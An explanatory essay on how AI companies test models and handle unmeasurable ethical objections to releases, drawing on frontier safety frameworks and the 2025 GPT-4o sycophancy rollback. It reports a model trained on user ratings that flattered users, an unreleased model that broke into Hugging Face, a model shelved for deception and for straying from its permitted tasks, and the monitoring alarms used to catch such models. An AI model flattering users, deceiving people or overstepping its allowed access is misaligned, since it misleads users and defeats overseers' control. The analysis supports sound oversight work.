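# Ethical objections that cannot be measured, and their standing in decisions to release AI models

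## What is an ethical objection without numbers, and what is formal standing?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before releasing them to the public. Most of these tests produce a score, and the scores strongly influence the decision to release, delay or cancel a model or feature. Occasionally a staff member, outside tester or adviser thinks a release would be wrong even though the model did well on every test. That person has an ethical objection without numbers. It may concern a harm that no available test measures, or it may not depend on harm at all. A bad score on certain tests can stop a release, but such an objection is guaranteed to have an effect only if a rule requires decision makers to respond to it. A rule of this kind gives the objection formal standing.

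### The tests, and what it means to pass them

An evaluation, or eval, is a test, usually scored, of what a model can do or how it behaves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its tests in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the most familiar kind, staff assemble a fixed set of prompts, the model answers them, and a person or another model marks the answers. OpenAI runs these "offline" evaluations on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and separately checks how a model responds in high-stakes situations, such as when a user brings up suicide.

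In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes this process for GPT-Live, a family of voice models. Testers from inside and outside the company started on a version with no safety training, to get a baseline, and then ran two more rounds as the safeguards improved. Their tests covered scams, impersonation, self-harm and emotional reliance, among other things. Red-teamers sometimes surprise a company, but according to *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), they generally test for harms that the provider anticipated.

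In an A/B test, the company gives some real users the new version, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the two groups on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and patterns of use. In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), data scientists from Netflix, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, call live experiments the gold standard for evidence of how real people react to something new, but they think organisations too often rely on them alone to make decisions. In one of their examples, a two-week experiment on a coding agent covers routine debugging, but users later adopt the agent for entirely different tasks. No amount of data from those two weeks can show the agent's effects on those later tasks.

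OpenAI has experienced model designers spend a good deal of time with each new model, in hands-on tests that it informally calls "vibe checks". The designers judge whether the model feels right, so an objection without numbers can easily start here.

Deployment simulation, a newer method, is meant to bring testing somewhat closer to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers take the openings of existing conversations, have the new model continue them, and use the results to forecast how often it will misbehave. After release, developers can compare the forecast with what users encounter.

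Only some evaluations can stop a launch. OpenAI calls these blocking evaluations, and in May 2025 they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Its tests for deception and hallucination (confident invention of facts) served more to track progress. Having both kinds is defensible. Chou and colleagues point out that a weakness at one debugging task need not delay the release of a coding agent, while a rare but damaging failure might be enough to block a launch even if average quality has improved. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that developers write down which results would lead them to release a model, withhold it or redesign it.

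A model that crosses a danger threshold also does not always fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies three models as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and OpenAI released them with extra safeguards. So a model passes when, with its safeguards taken into account, no blocking evaluation gives a result bad enough to stop the launch.

How much that proves depends on how common the feared harm would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the arithmetic. Suppose a model produces harmful output either at some worrying rate *p* or at half that rate, which the company would accept. Testers run *n* roughly independent prompts and see no harmful output. The clean result multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by

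[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of one well-known public test set, and a worrying rate of one in a hundred, those odds fall about fourteenfold, so a clean result is good evidence. If the worrying rate is one in a thousand, the odds are multiplied by 0.77, and the clean result hardly changes them. At one in a hundred thousand, a tenfold shift would take about 460,000 prompts. Kaur adds that the prompts must resemble real use, and that a good result must show more than that the model has learned to pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds a gap between how models perform in pre-release tests and how they perform in the world.

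The calculation also requires a scoring rule, because *p* is the rate of an event that someone has defined and can count. Without that definition, running more prompts does not help estimate *p*.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a company builds a companion feature with a warm, attentive voice for people who want someone to talk to. The feature passes every blocking evaluation and raises retention, the share of users who stay, by 8%. Four of the ten reviewers who look at it before launch object. Some say that lonely users will come to depend on it. Others say that feigning affection to keep people paying is deceitful whatever the outcome.

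The product team takes the 8% to mean that people like the feature, but a reviewer worried about dependence could see the first symptom of it. Retention figures cannot distinguish a contented user from one who finds it hard to leave. This is a problem because some of Chou's co-authors would judge evaluations by their connection to long-term goals such as retention and revenue.

### Objections that predict a harm

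The reviewers who fear dependence are making a harm objection. They predict damage that no available test measures. In *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, the philosopher Gary Comstock (2001) discusses the same kind of objection to genetically modified crops. He calls such objections extrinsic because they concern the results of a technology. He takes them seriously as grounds for testing and regulation, but he denies that they can justify even a moratorium by themselves. The harms might be small and the benefits larger, and nobody can know without doing the research.

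Some worries that sound unmeasurable can be measured with a suitable questionnaire and a funded month-long study, as researchers have started to do for companion chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people used a chatbot with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Voice initially appeared better than text, with less loneliness and less dependence, but the advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the questionnaires used in OpenAI and MIT's joint study: a standard one for loneliness, with answers from 1 to 4, and one for emotional dependence, with answers from 1 to 5.

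Some of the measured evidence goes against the objectors. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, includes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of twelve studies, which together do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. These findings do not rule out addiction, and a few weeks is a short time to detect a habit that might take a year to form. Still, a reviewer who says that lonely users *will* become dependent is claiming more than anyone has shown.

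Companies can also turn a harm objection into a routine test. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety testing for future models. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explains that another language model grades each response for whether it breaks the company's policies on unhealthy dependence. The score therefore measures the model's responses rather than the number of dependent users. Human graders would not remove all the doubt either, since clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

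For example, OpenAI launched GPT-Live with mixed scores for emotional reliance. On difficult prompts drawn from real voice conversations, the main model scored 0.82, down from its predecessor's 0.88, though OpenAI reports that the drop was not statistically significant. On artificial prompts, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. A reviewer worried about dependence could accept all these figures and still object, because a proxy supports a claim about a real outcome only if it predicts that outcome among the people concerned. Kaur takes this condition from medicine, where researchers learned to distrust drugs that improved a laboratory reading without helping the patient.

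The philosopher of technology Tsjalling Swierstra (2015), in *Identifying the Normative Challenges Posed by Technology's "Soft" Impacts*, offers an explanation for why some harms are tested for early and others late or never. Policymakers and engineers accept responsibility for "hard" impacts, which they can quantify, everybody agrees are harmful, and the technology directly causes. Dependence on an AI companion is hard to count, people disagree about whether it is bad, and the user helps to bring it about. Swierstra calls impacts like this "soft" and finds that nobody tends to be accountable for them. He regards the line between hard and soft as largely rhetorical, and it changes over time. Being "unnatural" used to count as a plain harm, while hardly anyone considered whether a product was sustainable. Engineers now treat unsustainability as a plain harm and pay little attention to whether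 a product is unnatural. Emotional reliance also seems to be moving from soft to hard.

His analysis implies that later tests will not settle every harm objection. A trial can establish that people talk to their AI companion for two hours every evening, but reviewers may still disagree about whether this is dependence or company, and so interpret the same result differently. They would do better to agree on what counts as harm before the trial starts.

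### Objections of principle

No trial would change the minds of the other objectors in the invented case. They object that pretending to love people in order to keep them paying is deceit, even if every user ends up happier. Comstock calls objections of this type intrinsic and notes that a sound one would achieve much more than other objections, because it could justify a permanent ban.

Ethical objections without numbers draw on deontological moral theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that most deontologists hold some choices to be wrong however good their effects. Deceit and lack of consent are common grounds for such objections. For example, a company that copies an actor's voice without asking wrongs the actor, even if the copy does the actor no damage. A reviewer may also object that a company has no right to make a certain choice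 for millions of people who never gave it that authority.

Exploitation is the least obvious ground, because it can leave everyone better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it as taking unfair advantage of someone, and recounts a case from John Locke in which a seller charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100. The captain is presumably glad to have the anchor, but Locke thought the price unjust because it took advantage of one buyer's particular need. Similarly, a survey showing that subscribers are satisfied would not refute a reviewer who thinks that the companion feature charges people for being lonely.

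One strand of deontology further sharpens the split among the four reviewers by distinguishing what people intend from what they merely foresee. Dependence would be a foreseen side effect of the companion feature, and large enough benefits might justify risking it. But the company intends the feigned affection, because that is how it keeps its subscribers, and on this view benefits cannot excuse an intended wrong.

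Consequentialists reject this view because they judge choices by their outcomes. For them, the complaint about deceit has to become a claim about outcomes, perhaps that people will lose trust in voices on the phone, or that being deceived is itself a bad outcome to be weighed with the rest. A release committee may well include people from both camps, in which case one will keep asking for a measurement that the other considers irrelevant.

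Objections of principle can still be criticized. Comstock examined four intrinsic arguments against genetically modified food and rejected them all, mostly by asking whether their supporters would apply the same principle elsewhere. If modifying a crop wrongly turns life into a commodity, so does selling ordinary wheat and pigs. He had published several objections to agricultural biotechnology years before, and reasoning of this kind changed his mind. The same method can be applied to the companion. A rule against feigned affection might also condemn a waiter whose warmth is part of the job. The objector can answer that diners know the warmth is part of the service, and that few of them are lonely and hoping the waiter loves them. The objection also depends on facts. If the companion regularly reminds users that it feels nothing, the charge of deceit is weaker, though philosophers who write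 about social robots disagree about what counts as deception by a machine.

Someone who raises a harm objection should say what result would change their mind, so that the company can look for that result in a trial or a small, closely watched release. The company should answer an objection of principle with an argument or a change to the feature, because offering to run another test ignores the objection.

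### The ladder of standing

An objector can have a lot of influence without formal standing, for instance because the chief executive happens to trust them. Formal standing comes from a rule and has degrees, each requiring more of the decision makers than the one before it.

1. Being heard: the objector can put the case to the people who decide, before they decide.
2. Being recorded: the objection goes into the file on the release, where others can later check it against events.
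3. Getting a written answer: the decision makers must reply with reasons before they go ahead.
4. Triggering a hold: the objection delays the release for a fixed period while the company considers it.
5. Shifting the burden of proof: those who want the release must show that the objection is mistaken or that they have met it.
6. Holding a veto: the objector, or a body that takes up the objection, can stop the release outright.

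After withdrawing a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on "qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. This gives the company more grounds for stopping a launch, but it does not by itself give a tester standing, such as a right to a reply or a delay.

The stronger forms of standing also work differently for the two kinds of objection. A hold helps address the fear of dependence if it lasts long enough to run a trial, which takes more than two weeks. For the charge of deceit, two weeks may be enough, because reviewers need time to argue and perhaps to redesign the feature, and waiting longer will not produce any data. The burden of proof is harder to apply. A company can meet it against a harm objection with evidence, provided that both sides agreed on the standard beforehand. Against an objection of principle it can offer only reasons, and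 whoever judges whether those reasons are good enough holds something close to a veto.

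## How do AI companies decide on a release, and where can an objection enter?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive or another senior leader decides whether to release a new model. Staff and outside experts influence the decision mainly through written reports on the model's dangers, and in some circumstances a board can overrule it. The companies describe these procedures in frontier safety frameworks, public documents that explain how they test their most advanced models for catastrophic risks and how they respond to the results. The frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. They don't cover the objection that a companion feature deceives lonely people or will make them dependent. That objection has to go through ordinary product review, for which the frameworks set no rules.

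### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure for every frontier model it plans to release, and for any other launch that might reach a new level of dangerous capability. Before such a launch, staff run automated evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how people interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from several parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed the High or Critical capability threshold, or asks for further tests, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

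For a model that has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that these protections work, and the risk that remains with them in place. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards. It tries to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

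At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release and can accept the residual risk. Leadership may reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without them, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members to one-year terms and picks the chair, who has the final say within the group. A member who opposes a launch can therefore be reappointed only by the leaders who want it.

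The board of directors comes last. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, including delaying or stopping a launch. The framework does not restrict the board's reasons, so in principle directors could stop the companion feature because they think feigned affection is wrong. But they would first have to hear of the objection, and nobody below them has a duty to pass it on.

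Objections can enter OpenAI's release process in a few ways. The person who compiles the Capabilities Report can include a doubt in it. The Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion, which becomes part of the evidence. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so they can see what they are objecting to. Complaints that OpenAI has broken or badly implemented its framework go through a separate reporting policy. OpenAI documents the group's decision and its reasoning, but the framework does not require it to record or answer dissent.

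This procedure came under strain in the summer of 2026. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Then on 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and begun to require stronger evidence that models behave as intended. It also promised to "evolve" the framework, which Constantin described as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI was still using the old thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

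Under one of the August changes, OpenAI runs software that monitors its most capable models during training and testing and raises an alarm if a model seems to be crossing a security boundary. The staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On the ladder of standing, this combines a hold with a shift in the burden of proof, because doubt alone is enough to stop the work. A person who objects to a release gets neither under the Preparedness Framework. The comparison is a little unfair, since interrupting a training run for an afternoon is less disruptive than interrupting a product launch. But it shows that OpenAI can write a rule that requires a pause when doubt is unresolved, and can accept the disruption.

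Release decisions depend on people as well as rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, shortly before the company's rules came under review. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. In November the company brought in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to study models and safeguards from inside the company, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangement includes protocols for settling disputes and for discussions with employees, so an employee with concerns may be able to raise them with the assessors. However, the assessors examine whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards and monitoring work, and a companion model designed to feign affection could pass all three checks by working as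 designed.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's procedure centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. Each report covers all the models publicly available at the time and some that only staff use. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write a draft, and the company asks for comments from other staff and usually from trusted outsiders. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

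Anthropic therefore puts an internal critic's criticism on file and automatically sends it to people above the decision makers, which OpenAI's framework does not promise. But the criticism arrives after the decision, and nobody has to answer it. Anthropic also asks specifically for comments on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Staff could present the fear of dependence as a gap in the analysis if dependence were among the risks being analysed, but the objection "This is deceitful" is not a comment on method.

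Timing is another difficulty, because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each release. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy ties the round of comments to the Risk Report. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant release decisions, so someone who objects to a launch between two reports would do best to persuade the officer directly.

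A Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Trust only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. A company argues from marginal risk when it says its model adds little danger because other developers' models pose the same danger anyway. Anthropic has good reason to want more people to review this argument, since any company in a race can make it and each company's use of it strengthens everyone else's. Someone who objects on principle would also distrust this argument most, because if feigning affection for money is wrong, a competitor doing the same does not make it less wrong. But the approval rule covers only catastrophic risks, so the argument that rivals already sell similar companions would not bring a companion feature before the board.

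The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect members of its board. Under the policy, the trustees receive regular briefings on risk and give their view before the board changes the policy. Since April 2026 they have also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or refuse the reviewers Anthropic selects. They have no veto over a release except in the case of marginal risk. They could replace directors who kept ignoring serious objections, but this takes time and may not affect a launch that is only a week away.

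Anthropic's policy ordinarily calls for both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a release, so the officer can presumably block one that the chief executive wants. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. The officer's power is the closest thing to a veto that a safety specialist has at either company, since OpenAI's advisory group has none.

Anthropic's commitment to pause used to be stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones may determine how fast the field moves. It still promises to delay in certain cases, for example if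 it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also states that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which allows it to act on any objection but does not oblige it to. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July, so the procedure an employee learned in spring may have been out of date by summer.

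### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers published similar frameworks in 2025. The September version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level of capability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A governance body within the company has to find the argument adequate before the model is released. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision after receiving a recommendation, which has to argue, among other things, that the model's benefits outweigh its residual risk.

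Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also of February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would not release a model it rated high-risk, and would stop developing one it rated critical, until it had reduced the risk. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 relied more on scores. One condition for deployment was that a model lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A reviewer who found a kind of dishonesty that MASK does not cover would have had no score to set against the MASK result. None of the four frameworks let an individual objector delay or veto a release. All four date from 2025, and later versions may exist.

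### What the frameworks leave out

OpenAI has two definitions of the harm it is guarding against. Its *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. This document sets a lower threshold, which includes risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Anthropic gives no figure but refers to existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

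The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across many incidents, however large the total. If a companion feature contributed to one suicide a week for two years, 104 people would die, more than twice OpenAI's lower figure, but no single incident would involve more than one death. Because OpenAI only lists these numbers among the risks it includes, it could in theory also count deaths that accumulate slowly. But the document then names four categories of risk, and dependence on a companion does not clearly belong to any of them.

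The Preparedness Framework has five criteria for the dangers that OpenAI tracks most closely, and dependence does not meet all of them. There must be a plausible path to the harm, which there is for dependence. The harm must be severe, which it might be if a feature had enough users. OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability, and the trials of companion chatbots suggest that researchers are making some progress with that. The outcome must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, which is debatable. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to repair, but dependence grows over months and may well be treatable. Even a perfect test for dependence would therefore not bring it within the framework. Many other ethical objections also lack a measurement and would still fall outside the framework if they had one.

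A concern can lack a clear place in a company's release procedures, as happened with persuasion at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI continued to study how its models persuade people and affect their emotional wellbeing, but outside the framework. The May 2026 document includes a related category, harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. Its examples are influence operations and election interference, though a reviewer might well think the definition also describes a voice designed to keep lonely people subscribing. The company calls its approach to the category exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it. Someone who objects on these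 grounds before a launch will have no failed test to point to, because OpenAI does not yet have a settled way to test for this category.

There is a case for keeping the frameworks narrow. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A committee that had to consider every complaint about a chatbot's tone would have less time for biological weapons. Both companies also say they deal with lesser harms elsewhere. Anthropic points to its research on societal impacts and its Usage Policy, which sets rules for what customers may do with its models. But rules for customers do little to address complaints about the company's own conduct, such as the charge that the companion deceives people.

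Objections of principle would not fit even if the scope were wider. In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. That is a reasonable way to assess the risk of a cyberattack, but a reviewer who considers the companion deceitful can agree with every figure in the report and still reject its conclusion. For these objections to have formal standing, the companies will need to let people challenge the weighing itself, either in this process or in another.

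### Judgement inside the frameworks

The companies' own decisions rest only partly on numbers, which weakens the case for dismissing an objection because it has none. OpenAI writes in both of its documents that evaluation results inform the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but that the decision also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence. That includes judging how good the evaluations were.

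In the Astra case, for example, OpenAI based its first announcement on test results "in addition to expert assessments", and concluded only that it could not rule out a Critical capability. It tightened its controls on that basis, and a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold in mid-August. After more evaluations, it decided that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Acting early on an uncertain judgement disrupted that work, but on this occasion it looks right. The experts had some advantages over an ethical objector, because they were judging whether a model could do something that OpenAI had already defined, and test results supported their judgement.

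OpenAI says it has sometimes applied this kind of caution, treating a model as having reached a new threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Missing evidence then counts against the release. A person who objects to the companion feature usually faces the opposite presumption, that a feature is acceptable until someone has measured the harm. The difference is partly justified, because an attack with a biological weapon cannot be undone, while a company can quickly withdraw a companion feature. It is less justified for users who have already confided in the companion for a year when the company withdraws it.

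On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it added that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder, and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5. The report set out an argument that other people could criticise.

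In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance, partly because they might miss new risks, and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from danger. The main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are judgements expressed in words, not figures calculated by counting failures on a test set. One is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment, in which a model generally pursues aims its makers did not intend, is "very unlikely". Another is that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

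The companies therefore cannot consistently reject an objection just because it is a matter of judgement, but they can ask whose judgement it is and what supports it. Expert judgement failed badly at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because, as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. An ethical objector can be just as wrong about lonely users. Colleagues, and sometimes outsiders, comment on the argument in a Risk Report before anyone acts on it, and it would be reasonable to review an ethical objection in the same way. The companies' frameworks do not currently provide for such a review, or for the influence an ethical objection might gain from it.

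### Releases that the companies held back

OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes stop releases, at considerable cost. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the first Astra model that was planned for October. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters (2026) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

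OpenAI's procedures covered these results. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company can argue that a dangerous model is safe enough by showing that it reliably follows instructions or that it shows very few signs of deception. The Journal's account of GPT-6.1 Astra would undermine both arguments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, places alignment testing at the stage when the company's own staff start to use a model, before customers do. By OpenAI's own standards, GPT-6.1 Astra failed a type of test that the company routinely runs.

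The case of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show how OpenAI treats an objection without numbers. That would take a model that did well on its tests while somebody credible argued against releasing it. A company willing to give up a flagship release for safety may also listen to a serious ethical objection, since both take a willingness to lose money. But a failed test makes it much easier to say no. The head of safety can show the results to the chief executive, the engineers know what they have to improve, and everybody can tell when they have improved it. The reviewers who dislike the companion feature have no results to show, and they can't give the engineers a target or a way to tell when it has been met.

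Anthropic's delay of November 2026 is slightly more ambiguous. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed a public release and restricted its own employees' use of the model, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes the same announcement as a delay in training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet at the standard "we believe more capable models require". Engineers can measure how many dangerous requests a classifier misses, so this shortfall too was measurable. But the number of misses that is acceptable is a matter of belief, as Amodei acknowledged by saying "we believe". The company could also extend the delay if it was "not satisfied"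 with its progress by January.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". On a generous reading, this could cover a tester's unease as well as a bad score. But the chief executive decides what looks wrong, and the essay's proposals for legislation concern risk assessment, testing and the pace of development.

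Anthropic also plans to trial a two-week wait before it uses a frontier model to help train future ones. The wait would apply even if no test had failed and no objection had succeeded. A similar wait before public release would give objectors time to be heard, but this one applies only to training, and customers could have the model before it ends.

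## What happened when testers' unease was set against good results?

In April 2025 OpenAI had good test results for an update to ChatGPT, but a few experienced testers thought something was wrong with it. The company released the update, withdrew it within days and published a frank explanation, so this is the best-documented case of its kind. In two older cases, Google overruled stronger objections to its chatbot Bard in 2023, and OpenAI delayed its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because of a worry it had little evidence for.

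### How an update to GPT-4o came to flatter people

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and OpenAI regularly adjusted its personality through further training. In this training, OpenAI scores the model's responses to prompts using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

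The signal from user ratings was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal combined with several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

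honest answer: 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. Suppose *w* starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each raise it by 0.1. Engineers who test either change alone will find that the honest answer still scores higher, because *w* is only 0.3. With both changes, *w* is 0.4 and training favours flattery.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none it ran before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how the company narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and A/B tested these on some users. Users preferred the responses of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to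 come back to it daily.

These A/B tests were a poor check on flattery. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also just used to train the model. A model trained to please people will probably get good ratings from them. The return visits were as ambiguous as the 8% rise in retention in the invented companion example, because people may come back to a flatterer as readily as to a useful assistant.

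Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says it explicitly weighed these subjective doubts against the positive results. It launched the update because users who had tried it liked it, and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April.

Complaints began right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the plan "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more worrying reports, including one of ChatGPT endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the standing instructions it gives the model, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. On 2 May it called the launch "the wrong call" and acknowledged that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other tests.

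### What the testers had noticed

By OpenAI's account, the warning was vague. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, however, that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion stayed on Slack and never became a formal test finding.

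It matters which account is more accurate because OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. A tester who called the update sycophantic would have been reporting a breach of company policy, which is harder to dismiss than a remark about tone. The reviewers who object to the invented companion may have no such rule to cite.

Even a vague warning could have led to a proper test. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to public datasets for measuring it. If OpenAI had held the update for a week and asked the testers exactly what felt off, its researchers could probably have run such a test. In its explanation, OpenAI mentions no deadline that a week's delay would have missed.

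The hands-on tests may have caught HH's obnoxious flattery but missed subtler flattery in GG, though. GG was the late-March version that OpenAI put back in HH's place, because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no tester who objected to GG before its release. People used GG for much longer than HH, and OpenAI did not introduce a less flattering default model until August. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases, if any.

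### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

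OpenAI has improved its measurements. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI both trained and judged the model using sycophancy scores, so some of the gain may reflect flattery that the scoring misses. Outside testing gives some reassurance. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. In September 2026 some users still thought ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, but five tests in TechRadar's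 *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* suggested otherwise.

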